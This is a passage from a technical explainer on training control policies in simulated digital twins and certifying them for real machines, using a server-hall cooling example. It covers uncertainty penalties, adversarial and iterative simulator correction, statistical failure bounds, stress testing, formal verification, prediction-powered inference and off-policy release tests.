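and keeps the average total of c̃ below the original limit. The weight λ sets the degree of caution. In the simulated tests, eight simulators were enough to keep the policy within the limit, and up to 32 added little to the training time.

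The team proves that the real safety cost stays below the limit if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error at every state and action. But λv meets this condition only under further assumptions, including that the real system is close to the average of the randomised simulators. The team's bound on the error has a separate term for the remaining mismatch, which agreement between the simulators does not reduce.

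In the hall, disagreement would be too weak a warning of error. With θ spread evenly between 2.0 and 2.5, the variance of the predicted temperature is 2.6 times as high at 50% fan speed as at 80%, but the real error of the average prediction is 11 times as high (3.5 °C against 0.3 °C). If the operator sets λ to give the right penalty at 80%, the penalty at 50% is less than a quarter of what it should be. Learned simulators can have this flaw too. In Joyjeet Singh's audit of the ANYmal D simulator, the disagreement was far smaller than the actual errors.

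The method nevertheless did well on real hardware. *SPiDR* trained policies purely in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, then ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the robot. For the robot, the safety limit applied to the number of time steps in which any joint came close to the end of its range. Policies trained with the penalty stayed within the limit on both machines, while those trained with plain randomisation met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware.

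Choosing λ uses real data, which weakens the claim that these policies need none. The team picks a range of values for which the penalty is about as large as the cost, starts with the highest value on the real machine, and lowers it until the measured cost approaches the limit. The first real run is therefore safe only if the starting value is high enough, which depends on how well the engineer knows the simulator's faults.

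The team also tried a simpler method, a uniform safety margin, by training race-car policies with a lower cost limit in simulation, including a limit of zero. This reduced the cost on the real car but not by enough, partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met the zero limit even in simulation. A uniform margin also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, including in states that the simulator predicts well.

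### Training the simulator against an adversary

The methods so far change how the policy is trained and leave the simulator's errors in place. Dann and colleagues instead look for the errors that a policy could exploit and correct them. They choose the simulator that minimises

max |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|

where the maximum is over all policies of interest. An adversary looks for the policy whose return the simulator misjudges most, and the simulator then changes to reduce that gap.

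Dann and colleagues break the problem into single steps, because searching every policy for the largest gap would be impractical. A neural network called a critic learns to tell recorded next states from simulated ones, and the simulator is wrong where the critic can do so easily. The critic's measure of error is then used to reward a policy that collects data in the real system, so the policy learns to go where the simulator is least accurate. The simulator trains on the new data, and the cycle repeats. Dann and colleagues prove that the largest gap is at most a constant times the most total error that any data-collecting policy could collect. The constant depends on how smoothly a policy's total reward varies with the state.

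They first compared prediction errors on five simulated control problems, using training data with few examples of difficult events such as ground contact. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced the error in the difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum problem, it raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but reduced the error in the difficult regions from 0.178 to 0.081. This can be a good trade for a twin that will be used to train policies, although a test under typical conditions would show only the higher error.

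In a second experiment, each method learned a simulator from a million steps in the target environment, and a new policy then trained only in that simulator. Policies trained in the adversarially learned simulators came close to the best possible return in the target environment on all four tasks, while those trained in conventional simulators, whose data came from a reward-seeking agent, failed on three. This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training prevents exploitation, but the target environments were also simulations, so the experiment did not include sensor faults, wear or the risk of damage.

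That risk is the main obstacle to using the method on a real plant. The data-collecting policy has to act in the real system, and it is designed to go where the twin is most wrong. In the server hall, it would soon try slow fan speeds. At five minutes a step, a million steps would also take nine and a half years. A twin of one hall could start from known physics and would need far less data. But the operator would still have to keep the data-collecting policy away from dangerous settings, so the twin would stay uncorrected there. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold if the data do not cover the states an exploiting policy would visit.

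Adversarial training also cannot remove an error that no setting of the simulator can fix. If the hall's simulator keeps the form θ/f and has data from 50% to 100% fan speed, θ = 3.33 gives the smallest maximum error. The twin is then 1.3 °C too cool at half speed and 1.3 °C too warm at full speed. The error at half speed is much smaller than the original twin's 3.4 °C, but the policy can still exploit the remaining error.

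### Retraining on the new policy's data

It is less dangerous to collect corrections by running the policy that the operator wants to use anyway. Ross and Bagnell proposed a method that does this in 2012. In each round, they fit the simulator to all the data collected so far, find a good policy in it, and run that policy on the real system. They add the data from that run, along with data from a fixed exploration policy, and repeat. If a policy exploits an error in the simulator, the next simulator is fitted to data that includes what really happened when the policy ran.

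The first round would still overheat the hall, because the policy trained in the original twin runs the fans at 33%, and an inlet reaches 39 °C. Suppose the operator then adds one reading per round to the three used for the original fit. The new fit gives θ = 5.0, and the next policy runs the fans at 72%, which is safe but wasteful. The following policy runs them at 68%, and later ones slowly approach 53%, the lowest speed that keeps the hall within the limit. If the operator instead discards the earlier readings each round and fits only the latest one, the policy alternates between 33% and 88% forever, and the hall overheats every other round.

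This works because the fixed form θ/f can match the hall at any one speed, though not at all speeds at once. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee similarly requires that some simulator of the chosen form fit all the collected data well. It also compares the final policy only with policies whose states the exploration data cover. The guarantee applies to the result after many rounds, so it does not make the early rounds safe.

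Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, used a similar cycle on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. Their simulator was a neural network that predicts camera images. They used reinforcement learning to find policies that scored well by exploiting errors in the network or in the learned reward. They then ran these policies on the robot, recorded the results, and trained the network on the recordings. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of data to 16.5 hours of general movement. People also explored the simulated scene through a virtual-reality headset to find places where it looked wrong. They trained the final policies entirely in the network, and these policies ran on the real robot without further training.

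Deliberately running a policy that exploits the twin's flaws is reasonable when the worst likely outcome is a dropped box. The hall's operator would need to limit each round, for example by letting the fans run at most five percentage points slower than in any earlier data.

Other researchers also shorten simulated runs so that errors have less time to build up. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned simulators for robots, describes a method called WoVR that retrains the simulator alongside the policy and starts simulated runs from selected frames of recorded ones. The survey recommends using simulated experience only where data support the simulator, but warns that meeting this condition does not by itself show that the policy has improved in reality.

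### The price of caution

Caution reduces performance when it rules out actions that are safe in reality. The table shows the lowest fan speed that each of several training methods would allow in the hall. It uses the common approximation that a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed.

| Training | Lowest fan speed | Fan power (share of full power) | Hottest real inlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original twin, θ = 2.28 | 33% | 3% | 39 °C |
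| θ from 2.0 to 2.5, limit met in every simulator | 36% | 5% | 36 °C |
| A perfect twin | 53% | 15% | 27 °C |
| θ from 2.0 to 4.0, limit met in every simulator | 57% | 19% | 26 °C |
| Only fan speeds found in the logs | 80% | 51% | 23 °C |

Using the wide range saves almost as much as a perfect twin would, while staying within the logs gives up most of the possible saving. If the operator widened the range to θ = 7, the policy would have to run the fans at full speed all the time and would save nothing.

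These training methods reduced performance in some experiments but not in others. In simulated tests by Muratore and colleagues, EPOpt, which concentrates on the worst simulators, did less well than the other policies under normal conditions but better under difficult ones, such as low friction. The *SPiDR* policies walked about as well on the Go1 as those trained with plain randomisation. They scored higher on the race car because the other policies, which were bolder, often overshot the target. In a simulated balancing task, however, the value of λ that kept the policy safe under every mismatch tested also lowered its reward. Too heavy a penalty can rule out every policy, and the operator then needs a better simulator or careful learning on the real system.

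The operator cannot tell from the logs how cautious to be, because they support a range for θ of 2.0 to 2.5 and give no reason to extend it to 4.0. A short trial at 60% fan speed would give a reason to extend it. The hottest inlet would reach 25.6 °C, which is within the limit, and that reading would imply θ = 3.3.

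## Searching for failures in the twin and counting the passes

After training, the operator freezes the candidate policy and runs it on 1,000 new simulated days. If the policy fails in the twin with probability p per day, and the days are independent, its chance of passing all 1,000 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 0.3%, and smaller when p is larger. If the policy passes every day, the operator can therefore state with 95% confidence that its failure rate in the twin is at most 0.3% per day. The 95% means that a policy with a higher failure rate would fail the test more than 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this policy meets the limit, which also depends on how good the candidates were to begin with.

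For n clean runs, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n:

| Simulated days | Bound with no failures | Bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

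A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 simulated days without a failure, or 82 years. If the twin takes a minute to simulate a day, the full run takes three weeks on one computer or half an hour on 1,000.

### Conditions for the bound

The policy has to stay the same throughout the test. If an engineer changes a setting after day 600, the operator has 600 failure-free days for one policy and 400 for another, and can't add them together.

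The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the operator has weather records for only ten days and runs each of them 100 times with new sensor noise. That makes 1,000 runs but only ten samples of weather. If the policy always fails in a kind of weather that occurs on one day in 20, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten records contains it, in which case all 1,000 runs will pass.

The simulated days must come from the distribution of real use, with each kind of weather, load and fault as frequent as in the hall. Suppose the policy fails on 10% of days with a fan fault and on no others. The twin produces fan faults on 0.1% of days, but the real hall has them on 5%. The failure rate is then 0.01% in the test and 0.5% in the hall, even if the twin's physics is perfect. A test of 1,000 days has a 90% chance of showing no failures, and the operator would then report an upper bound of 0.3%,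 which is below the hall's actual failure rate.

Finally, the test days must not have influenced the policy. If the policy fails on three of the 1,000 days and engineers retrain it on those three until it passes, a second run through the same 1,000 days will probably have no failures. But the retraining produced that result, so the formula no longer applies and the operator needs 1,000 new days.

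Testing each retrained version on new days doesn't fully solve the problem if the operator can keep retraining until one passes. Suppose every version still fails on 0.3% of days. If each has a 5% chance of passing its test without a failure, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%. An operator who reports only the successful test would claim 95% confidence, even though the procedure accepts a policy with this failure rate more often than not.

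One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among the attempts. With 20 planned attempts, each may have a 0.25% chance of wrongly passing a policy, which takes about 2,000 clean days per attempt instead of 1,000. If the number of attempts is unknown, the operator can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then needs about 1,230 clean days, and each later one needs about 230 more than the one before.

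### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more frequent in the test and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a fan seizes on one day in 1,000, and the policy then fails 10% of the time. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The operator doesn't know this rate and estimates it as follows:

1. Write down the real probability of each scenario, P(x). Here it is 0.001 for a day with a seized fan and 0.999 for any other day.
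2. Choose new probabilities for the test, q(x), such as 0.5 for each kind of day.
3. Run 1,000 days. About 500 will have a seized fan, and the policy will fail on about 50 of them.
4. Multiply each failure by its weight, P(x)/q(x) = 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and divide the total by the number of runs. The estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Ordinary sampling would need more than 500,000 days to estimate the rate as precisely. The operator can also correct the fault probability later without new runs. If fans turn out to seize on one day in 100, every weight is ten times as large and the estimate becomes 1 in 1,000.

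The estimate is right on average as long as every scenario that can lead to failure has some chance of appearing in the test. If the operator simulated only days with a seized fan, the estimate would miss any failures on other days. Even the half-and-half test is weak evidence about ordinary days, because 500 of them without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.6%, which is 60 times the estimated total. A single failure on an ordinary day would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate twentyfold. Importance sampling therefore saves the most runs when engineers already know which conditions are dangerous.

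### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

In traffic, many cars make many choices, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all the altered choices. If the test changes most of them, the weights vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by altering very few choices. The simulated cars drive as people do in recorded traffic, except that a neural network occasionally makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test. The network learns when to do this through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the precision of the crash estimate.

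Most moments in traffic can't lead to a crash, so ordinary training gives the network almost nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. In their main simulation, the car under test drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32% of runs in the learned traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 runs on average in the learned traffic and 190 million in natural traffic.

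The team could check the weighted estimate because they had also simulated 234 million runs in natural traffic, which most users of the method could not do. The check matters because a weighted estimate can be wrong. When the team trained a network for comparison on traffic it generated itself, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

The team also trained the traffic in digital twins of two test tracks, then ran a real car, driven by the open-source software Autoware, on the tracks among simulated vehicles. The crash estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

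Members of the team have since proposed a test, to be run by independent assessors, that includes this method. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the method with an exam similar to a driving-licence test, which checks set skills at several levels of risk. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applies both tests to a newer version of Autoware in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles when no other kind of driver was present, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated rate was 3,010 crashes per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

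In the skills exam, Autoware passed 6 of 14 skills. When a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of cases. The exam includes more high-risk cases than real traffic by design, so this figure is not a crash rate for such encounters. The exam did not reveal a fault that appeared in the simulated laps. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware replanned its path and then stopped permanently. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it.

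The crash estimate has a large gap because the testers gave Autoware the true positions of all vehicles instead of letting it detect them with its sensors. Agreement with human crash records is evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic, but it can't show how well Autoware's perception would work. Liu and colleagues also consider realistic imitation of human driving over long periods an unsolved problem.

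### Looking for the most likely failure

Engineers who want to repair a policy may need only an example of how it fails. For this they can use adaptive stress testing, in which a second agent, the adversary, learns to make the policy fail through events that are as likely as possible:

1. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a jump in server load, a sensor error or a seized fan.
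2. The policy under test responds, and the simulator calculates the next state.
3. The adversary receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward, so unlikely disturbances cost it more. A run that ends without a failure brings a large penalty.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary over many runs, and the engineers keep the most probable failure it has found.

Adding the logarithms corresponds to multiplying the probabilities of independent events. Suppose the server hall overheats if a fan seizes during a load peak, which happens on one day in 20,000, or if three sensors stick at once, which happens on one day in a billion. A search that rewards all failures equally could return the three stuck sensors. Adaptive stress testing favours the seized fan, which is the more likely failure and so the one to repair first. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box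 Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an early application in which Lee and colleagues tested a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system by searching for the most likely flight paths to a mid-air collision.

The search doesn't estimate how often the policy fails. The most likely failure may have a probability of one in a million per day, but if 500 others are just as likely, the policy fails on about one day in 2,000. The number of failures found doesn't measure the failure rate either, because the adversary is designed to produce them and may find the same one repeatedly.

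A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the adversary used in the search may be bad at finding them. Feng and colleagues trained an adversary to cause crashes by controlling the eight cars nearest to the car under test. It made no progress with ordinary reinforcement learning. After they removed the noncritical time steps, which made up 99.3% of the data, the adversary learned to cause crashes with the same car. In one of these crashes, three vehicles surrounded the tested car.

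The starting conditions also affect what a search can find. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing automated driving, trains an adversary and then replays its successful manoeuvres from other starting positions, which reveals further failures. Milder conditions can also reveal failures that the hardest ones miss. In the hall, a policy might cope with a 35 °C afternoon but overheat an inlet on a mild morning by slowing the fans too far. If the hardest tasks reveal no failures and nobody knows where the failures are, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible conditions.

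### A certified policy on real machines

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) put the search for failures and the count of passes into one training loop. They used it to train policies for a cart that balances a pole and for a four-rotor drone (quadrotor). Each policy had to respect limits on position, angle and speed. For example, the cart had to stay within 35 cm of its target position and keep the pole within 0.8 radians (46°) of upright.

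Training begins with a small region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably safe for a simplified model. The algorithm trains a neural network policy on scenarios from this region and then tests it on new random ones. If the policy breaks a limit or scores too low in a scenario, the algorithm adds that scenario to the training set, retrains the policy, and restarts the test from scratch. When the policy passes, the algorithm enlarges the region and repeats the process. A pass means, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios from the region lead to a failure. By the formula above, a fixed-length test needs 459 runs without a failure to support this claim. Testing on new scenarios avoids counting training cases as passes. But each round has its own chance of accepting a bad policy, so the 99% confidence would not hold for the whole loop unless later rounds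 were stricter.

The final regions were 6 times as large as the provably safe region for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. Four kinds of policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning all failed the test. They broke the limits in 2.6% to 54% of scenarios, although their average rewards had settled at similar levels.

Curcio and colleagues then ran the certified policies on a real cart and a real quadrotor, with and without a powerful fan blowing. In still air, a version trained with noise in its observations and actions settled the cart in 58 to 85 time steps (under two seconds), while the linear controller took 953 to 1,000. On the quadrotor, the noise-trained version followed the route most accurately, and the linear controller failed when the fan was on.

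These are good results, but they don't show how much the certificate contributed, because the team ran no uncertified neural policies on the hardware for comparison. Passing the test also didn't guarantee success. Policies from the first training stage had passed it for the small starting region, yet one could not stabilise the cart, and both quadrotor policies failed in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large certified region is essential for transfer, but the later policies had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios, which could explain the difference equally well.

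A failure rate of 1% per run may be acceptable for a small drone in a cage, but in the server hall it would mean three or four failed days a year.

### Proving that the policy cannot fail in the model

Formal verification can prove a worst-case claim about the twin. Suppose that, under the candidate policy, the difference between an inlet's temperature and 24 °C shrinks by 10% in each simulated step, while weather and server load change it by at most 0.2 °C. If the day starts within 1 °C of 24 °C, the difference is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 = 1.1 °C after one step and 1.19 °C after two. It can never exceed 2 °C, because even a difference of 2 °C would be at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2 °C after the next step. The inlet therefore stays at or below 26 °C for every permitted start and sequence of disturbances. Random testing would almost never draw the worst sequence, in which every disturbance pushes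 the temperature the same way.

For a neural network that controls a nonlinear system, software has to calculate such limits step by step. It starts with the set of all permitted starting states, calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach next, and repeats this for each later step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the policy is safe in the model up to the chosen horizon. The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with every step. An overlap may therefore be a real failure or only a result of the approximation.

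The systems that software can verify this way are still small. The 2026 competition for such tools used 12 test problems with at most 12 state variables, according to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The table gives some results for one of the tools, CORA:

| System | State variables | Horizon | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 s | Proved safe | 3 s |
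| Quadrotor reaching a height | 12 | 5 s | Proved | 33 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | Proved for a smaller set of starting states | 227 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Failure found | 7 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No answer | 95 s |

The smaller set for the cart had 40% of the original width in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of the volume. The spacecraft has only four state variables and looked stable in simulated runs, but the calculated sets grew until they were useless. The way a policy is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary policy and 2 seconds to verify one whose training allowed for uncertainty about the state.

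In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett still call scalability the central obstacle. Their tool verified six of the eight test problems that had a valid proof, more than any of the five other tools they tested. All six tools failed on a discrete-time version of the quadrotor problem, although CORA had solved the continuous-time version. The operator of the server hall could probably verify a policy against a simplified model with a few temperatures, but not against a detailed airflow simulation with thousands of variables.

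The model in such a proof can be a learned simulator. One problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) is to prove that a neural controller is stable when a second neural network, trained to approximate a quadrotor's motion, replaces the physics. The proof covers every state in the chosen region, but only for the motion the second network predicts. Similarly, software could prove that the server hall's original twin, with its fixed air leakage, never exceeds 27 °C with the fans at 34% speed, but the hottest inlet in the real hall would still reach 37 °C.

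## Using a few real trials to certify a policy trained in the twin

Passing a test in the twin does not guarantee that a policy will work on the real system, but a few real runs can correct the twin's estimate of its performance, using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. Earlier studies applied this method to data in which people had labeled a few examples, such as images of galaxies, and a machine-learning model had labeled the rest. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to robots by replacing the human labels with real trials and the model's labels with simulated ones.

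Suppose the operator of the server hall simulates the candidate on 10,000 days and gets an average of 5,150 kWh a day. The candidate then runs the real hall on 50 randomly chosen days, and the hall uses an average of 5,290 kWh a day. The operator replays the weather and server load of those 50 days in the twin, which gives an average of 5,210 kWh. The twin's average for those days is 80 kWh too low, so the corrected estimate is 5,150 + 80 = 5,230 kWh a day. The real days alone would have given 5,290 kWh, but those days were more demanding than average in the twin.

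With N simulated trials and n paired ones, the formula is

estimate = average of f over the N simulated trials + average of (Y − f) over the n paired trials

where Y is the real result and f the simulated one. A constant error in the twin cancels, because it raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount. The estimate is right on average however bad the twin is, provided that the real and simulated days come from the same distribution. Fifty consecutive days in spring would not meet this condition.

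### How many real trials the twin saves

The estimate varies less when the twin predicts real results better. The operator can reduce a poor twin's influence by multiplying f by a weight w in both terms. When N is very large, the variance of the estimate is Var(Y − wf)/n. The best weight reduces this to Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results on the paired trials. So n real trials with the twin give the same variance as n/(1 − ρ²) real trials without it. The table shows this equivalent number for 50 real trials. Its last column assumes that real and simulated results have the same variance.

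| Correlation ρ | With the best weight | With a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 55 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 98 | 83 |
| 0.9 | 263 | 250 |

With a weight of 1 and a correlation below 0.5, the operator would do better to ignore the twin.

The method helps much less with rare failures than with electricity use. If the candidate passes all 50 real days, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 5.8% of days fail. Even 98 real days without a failure would lower this limit only to 3.0%. If the twin lacks the fault that causes the failures, its results are uncorrelated with them, so the simulated days add no information about how often they occur.

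### Tests with robot arms

Badithela's team tested its version of the method, SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up and places objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it on the other objects, giving partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. With 60 paired trials and 700 additional simulated ones, the correlation was about 0.7. The 90% confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, and the team needed over 25% fewer hardware trials for the same precision.

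The second policy was π0, a general-purpose robot model that the team had fine-tuned on seven objects. The correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. When the team left out the hardest starting position, the policy nearly always succeeded, with an average score of 0.98. The correlation fell to −0.05 and SureSim saved nothing. The real scores had a variance of 0.014, but the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, so the correction added more noise than it removed.

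A saving of 25% is well below the roughly 50% that a correlation of 0.7 allows in theory. This is probably partly because SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials, which makes them wider than the usual approximate intervals. The experiment also departed from the method's main assumption. The additional simulated objects came from a public library, and π0 scored 0.77 on them in simulation, against 0.82 on the simulated copies of the real objects. The correction can't remove this difference, because it compares simulation with reality only on the paired objects.

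Pairing is impossible if, for example, the real logs come from an older version of the policy. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on such logs, simulations and data from other machines to predict the real result of a scenario, then uses the predictions in place of f. The estimate remains correct on average as long as some real results are kept out of the training and used for the correction. In tests on driving and robot manipulation, the variance fell by up to 38.4%, so at best 50 real trials would give about the same precision as 81 without the method.

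Very small tests can make the gain look larger than it is. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected simulated success rates with 20 real trials at a time. Across three sets of 20, the standard deviation of one policy's estimate fell from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6. But the paired outcomes reported for the two policies imply correlations of only about 0.3 and 0.5. Even with the best weight, such correlations would reduce the standard deviation by only 5% to 12%, so most of the improvement was probably due to chance.

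### Good rankings from poor pairs

Several robotics papers report much higher correlations, but they compare the average scores of different policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the robot and its surroundings with a neural network that generates video. Across eight policies, its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard based on real trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies at several levels of difficulty. In *DREAM* (2026), the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks. The simulator ranked all three policies correctly on both, though a random ranking would have a one in six chance of being correct on each task. The simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case.

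*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators on the same nine tabletop tasks, using five policies and 1,115 real trials. The average correlations between simulated and real results were 0.79, 0.73 and 0.40. The correlations also depended on the type of change being tested. One simulator reached 0.99 with reworded instructions but only 0.24 with changes to the lighting or image quality. Some of the mismatch may be due to chance, because each policy had only five real trials per task and type of change.

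Fine-tuning the policies on a little data from the best simulator raised that simulator's average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. This may help a developer choose between policies, but the scores then apply to modified versions of them. To certify a policy, an operator has to test the version that will run on the machine.

To tell whether the twin will save real trials in prediction-powered inference, the operator needs the correlation between real and simulated results across paired trials of the candidate policy. A high correlation between policies isn't enough, because a simulator can give every policy the right success rate and still be wrong about which trials succeed. In the SureSim test where paired trials had a correlation of −0.05, the average scores were close, at 0.98 in reality and 0.93 in simulation.

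### Judging the candidate from the baseline's runs

Prediction-powered inference requires running the uncertified candidate policy on the real system. This is acceptable for a robot arm that may drop a toy, but 50 days of trials could damage the servers. Off-policy evaluation avoids this risk by estimating the candidate's cost from runs of the baseline policy.

It applies importance-sampling weights to actions instead of test conditions. Suppose the baseline chooses at random between two fan speeds, 80% on nine steps in ten and 75% on the rest. The candidate would choose each speed half the time. A logged step at 75% gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a step at 80% gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Suppose also that an inlet overheats on 2% of the steps at 75% and never at 80%. Of 1,000 logged steps, about 100 will be at 75%, and the inlet will overheat on about two of those. The weighted estimate is then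 2 × 5/1,000 = 1%, which is the candidate's true rate.

This calculation doesn't use the twin. The real hall produced every logged outcome, and the weights correct only for how often each policy picks each action. Over a longer run, the weight of a penalty at step t is the product of the ratios for all actions up to that step, because earlier actions helped cause the state in which the penalty occurred.

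Tangri and Calliess built a release test called Dejavu on this method. It works in five stages:

1. The baseline runs the real system and the operator logs its runs.
2. A training algorithm starts from the baseline and looks for a better policy in the simulator, with a penalty for moving too far from the baseline. The operator then freezes the result as the candidate.
3. For each logged run, the test adds up the weighted penalties. It caps every weight at a fixed value, which was e (about 2.72) in the experiments.
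4. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average cost.
5. If the bound is below the cost limit, the candidate replaces the baseline. If not, the operator collects more runs or rejects the candidate.

### A bound that allows the operator to stop at any time

An ordinary 95% bound is valid when the number of runs is fixed in advance. An operator who recalculates it after every run and stops at the first pass will accept unsafe policies too often. Dejavu avoids this error with a calculation modelled on a series of bets.

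Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on every run that the candidate's cost is below the limit. Let y be the weighted cost of the run and m the limit, both as a share of the largest possible cost. After each run, the capital is multiplied by

1 + b(m − y)

where b is the size of the bet, which the gambler chooses before seeing the result. If the true average is at or above the limit, the capital cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. When it does reach 20, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the candidate is within the limit. Because "ever" covers every possible stopping point, the operator can check after each run.

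Like repeated tests in the twin, repeated release tests have to share the permitted risk. Dejavu sets a total for the system's whole life and divides it into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. When a candidate passes, the next test gets the risk that the successful test used, in addition to its own share. The proof allows this because a correct pass doesn't count against the total. Over a long series of passes, the risk available to each test levels off at about 65% of the total instead of shrinking towards zero. After a rejection, the next candidate can use the same logged runs.

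In the experiments, the total was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the first baseline was unsafe. If the assumptions hold, there is at least a 90% chance that no policy ever released has an average cost above the limit, no matter how inaccurate the simulator is.

### What a better twin saves

The twin's accuracy affects how much real data the test needs. If the twin underestimates costs, training will produce candidates whose real costs are close to the limit or above it. The closer a candidate's cost is to the limit, the more runs it takes to show that it is below the limit. When the weighted costs vary widely, halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

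Certifying even an excellent candidate can take a lot of data. In the hall, a day can have 288 overheated steps, so with weights capped at 2.72 the largest possible cost is 783. A limit of 0.5 steps a day is a tiny share of that. At the largest bet Dejavu allows, a single test at 95% confidence would need about 9,400 days of logs, or 26 years, even if no inlet ever overheated. If the operator instead counted each failed day as a cost of 1 and set a limit of 1%, the test would need about 1,600 days. Running the candidate itself would support the same claim after only 300 days without a failure, so off-policy evaluation is safer but needs about five times as much data.

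### Three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, with 20 training runs for each. The "production" systems were also simulations, but they differed from the training simulators in parameters such as motor strength and mass. In one task, the production system also applied commands a step late. In every task, each step that breaks the safety rule receives a penalty of 1.

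| Task | Steps that count as unsafe | Limit on average discounted cost | Average production steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity, a running robot | Speed above 3.21 m/s | 5 | 9.57 million |
| PointGoal, a robot that drives to a target | Robot inside a hazard region or next to a wall | 8 | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake, a walk across a 4 × 4 grid | Agent on an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.80 million |

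The experiments compared Dejavu with three other methods. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which learns directly in the production system, earned the highest rewards but often released policies that broke the limit. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), an older method that also tests candidates on the baseline's data, was safe but hardly improved on the first policy. *SPiDR*, which adds a penalty where simulators disagree, stayed safe without a release test. Dejavu kept unsafe releases within the permitted rate on all three tasks and earned higher rewards than HCPI and *SPiDR*.

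The comparison with HCPI doesn't isolate the effect of the release test, because HCPI trained its candidates on a fifth of the production data while Dejavu trained them in a simulator. *SPiDR* is listed as using no production data, but that figure leaves out the trials used to set its penalty. Twenty runs are also too few to check a 10% risk closely, since the true rate of unsafe releases could be as high as 14% even if none occurred in those runs.

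Collecting this much data would be impractical for many machines. At one step every five minutes, the server hall would need 91 years to complete 9.57 million steps.

### Where the guarantee can fail

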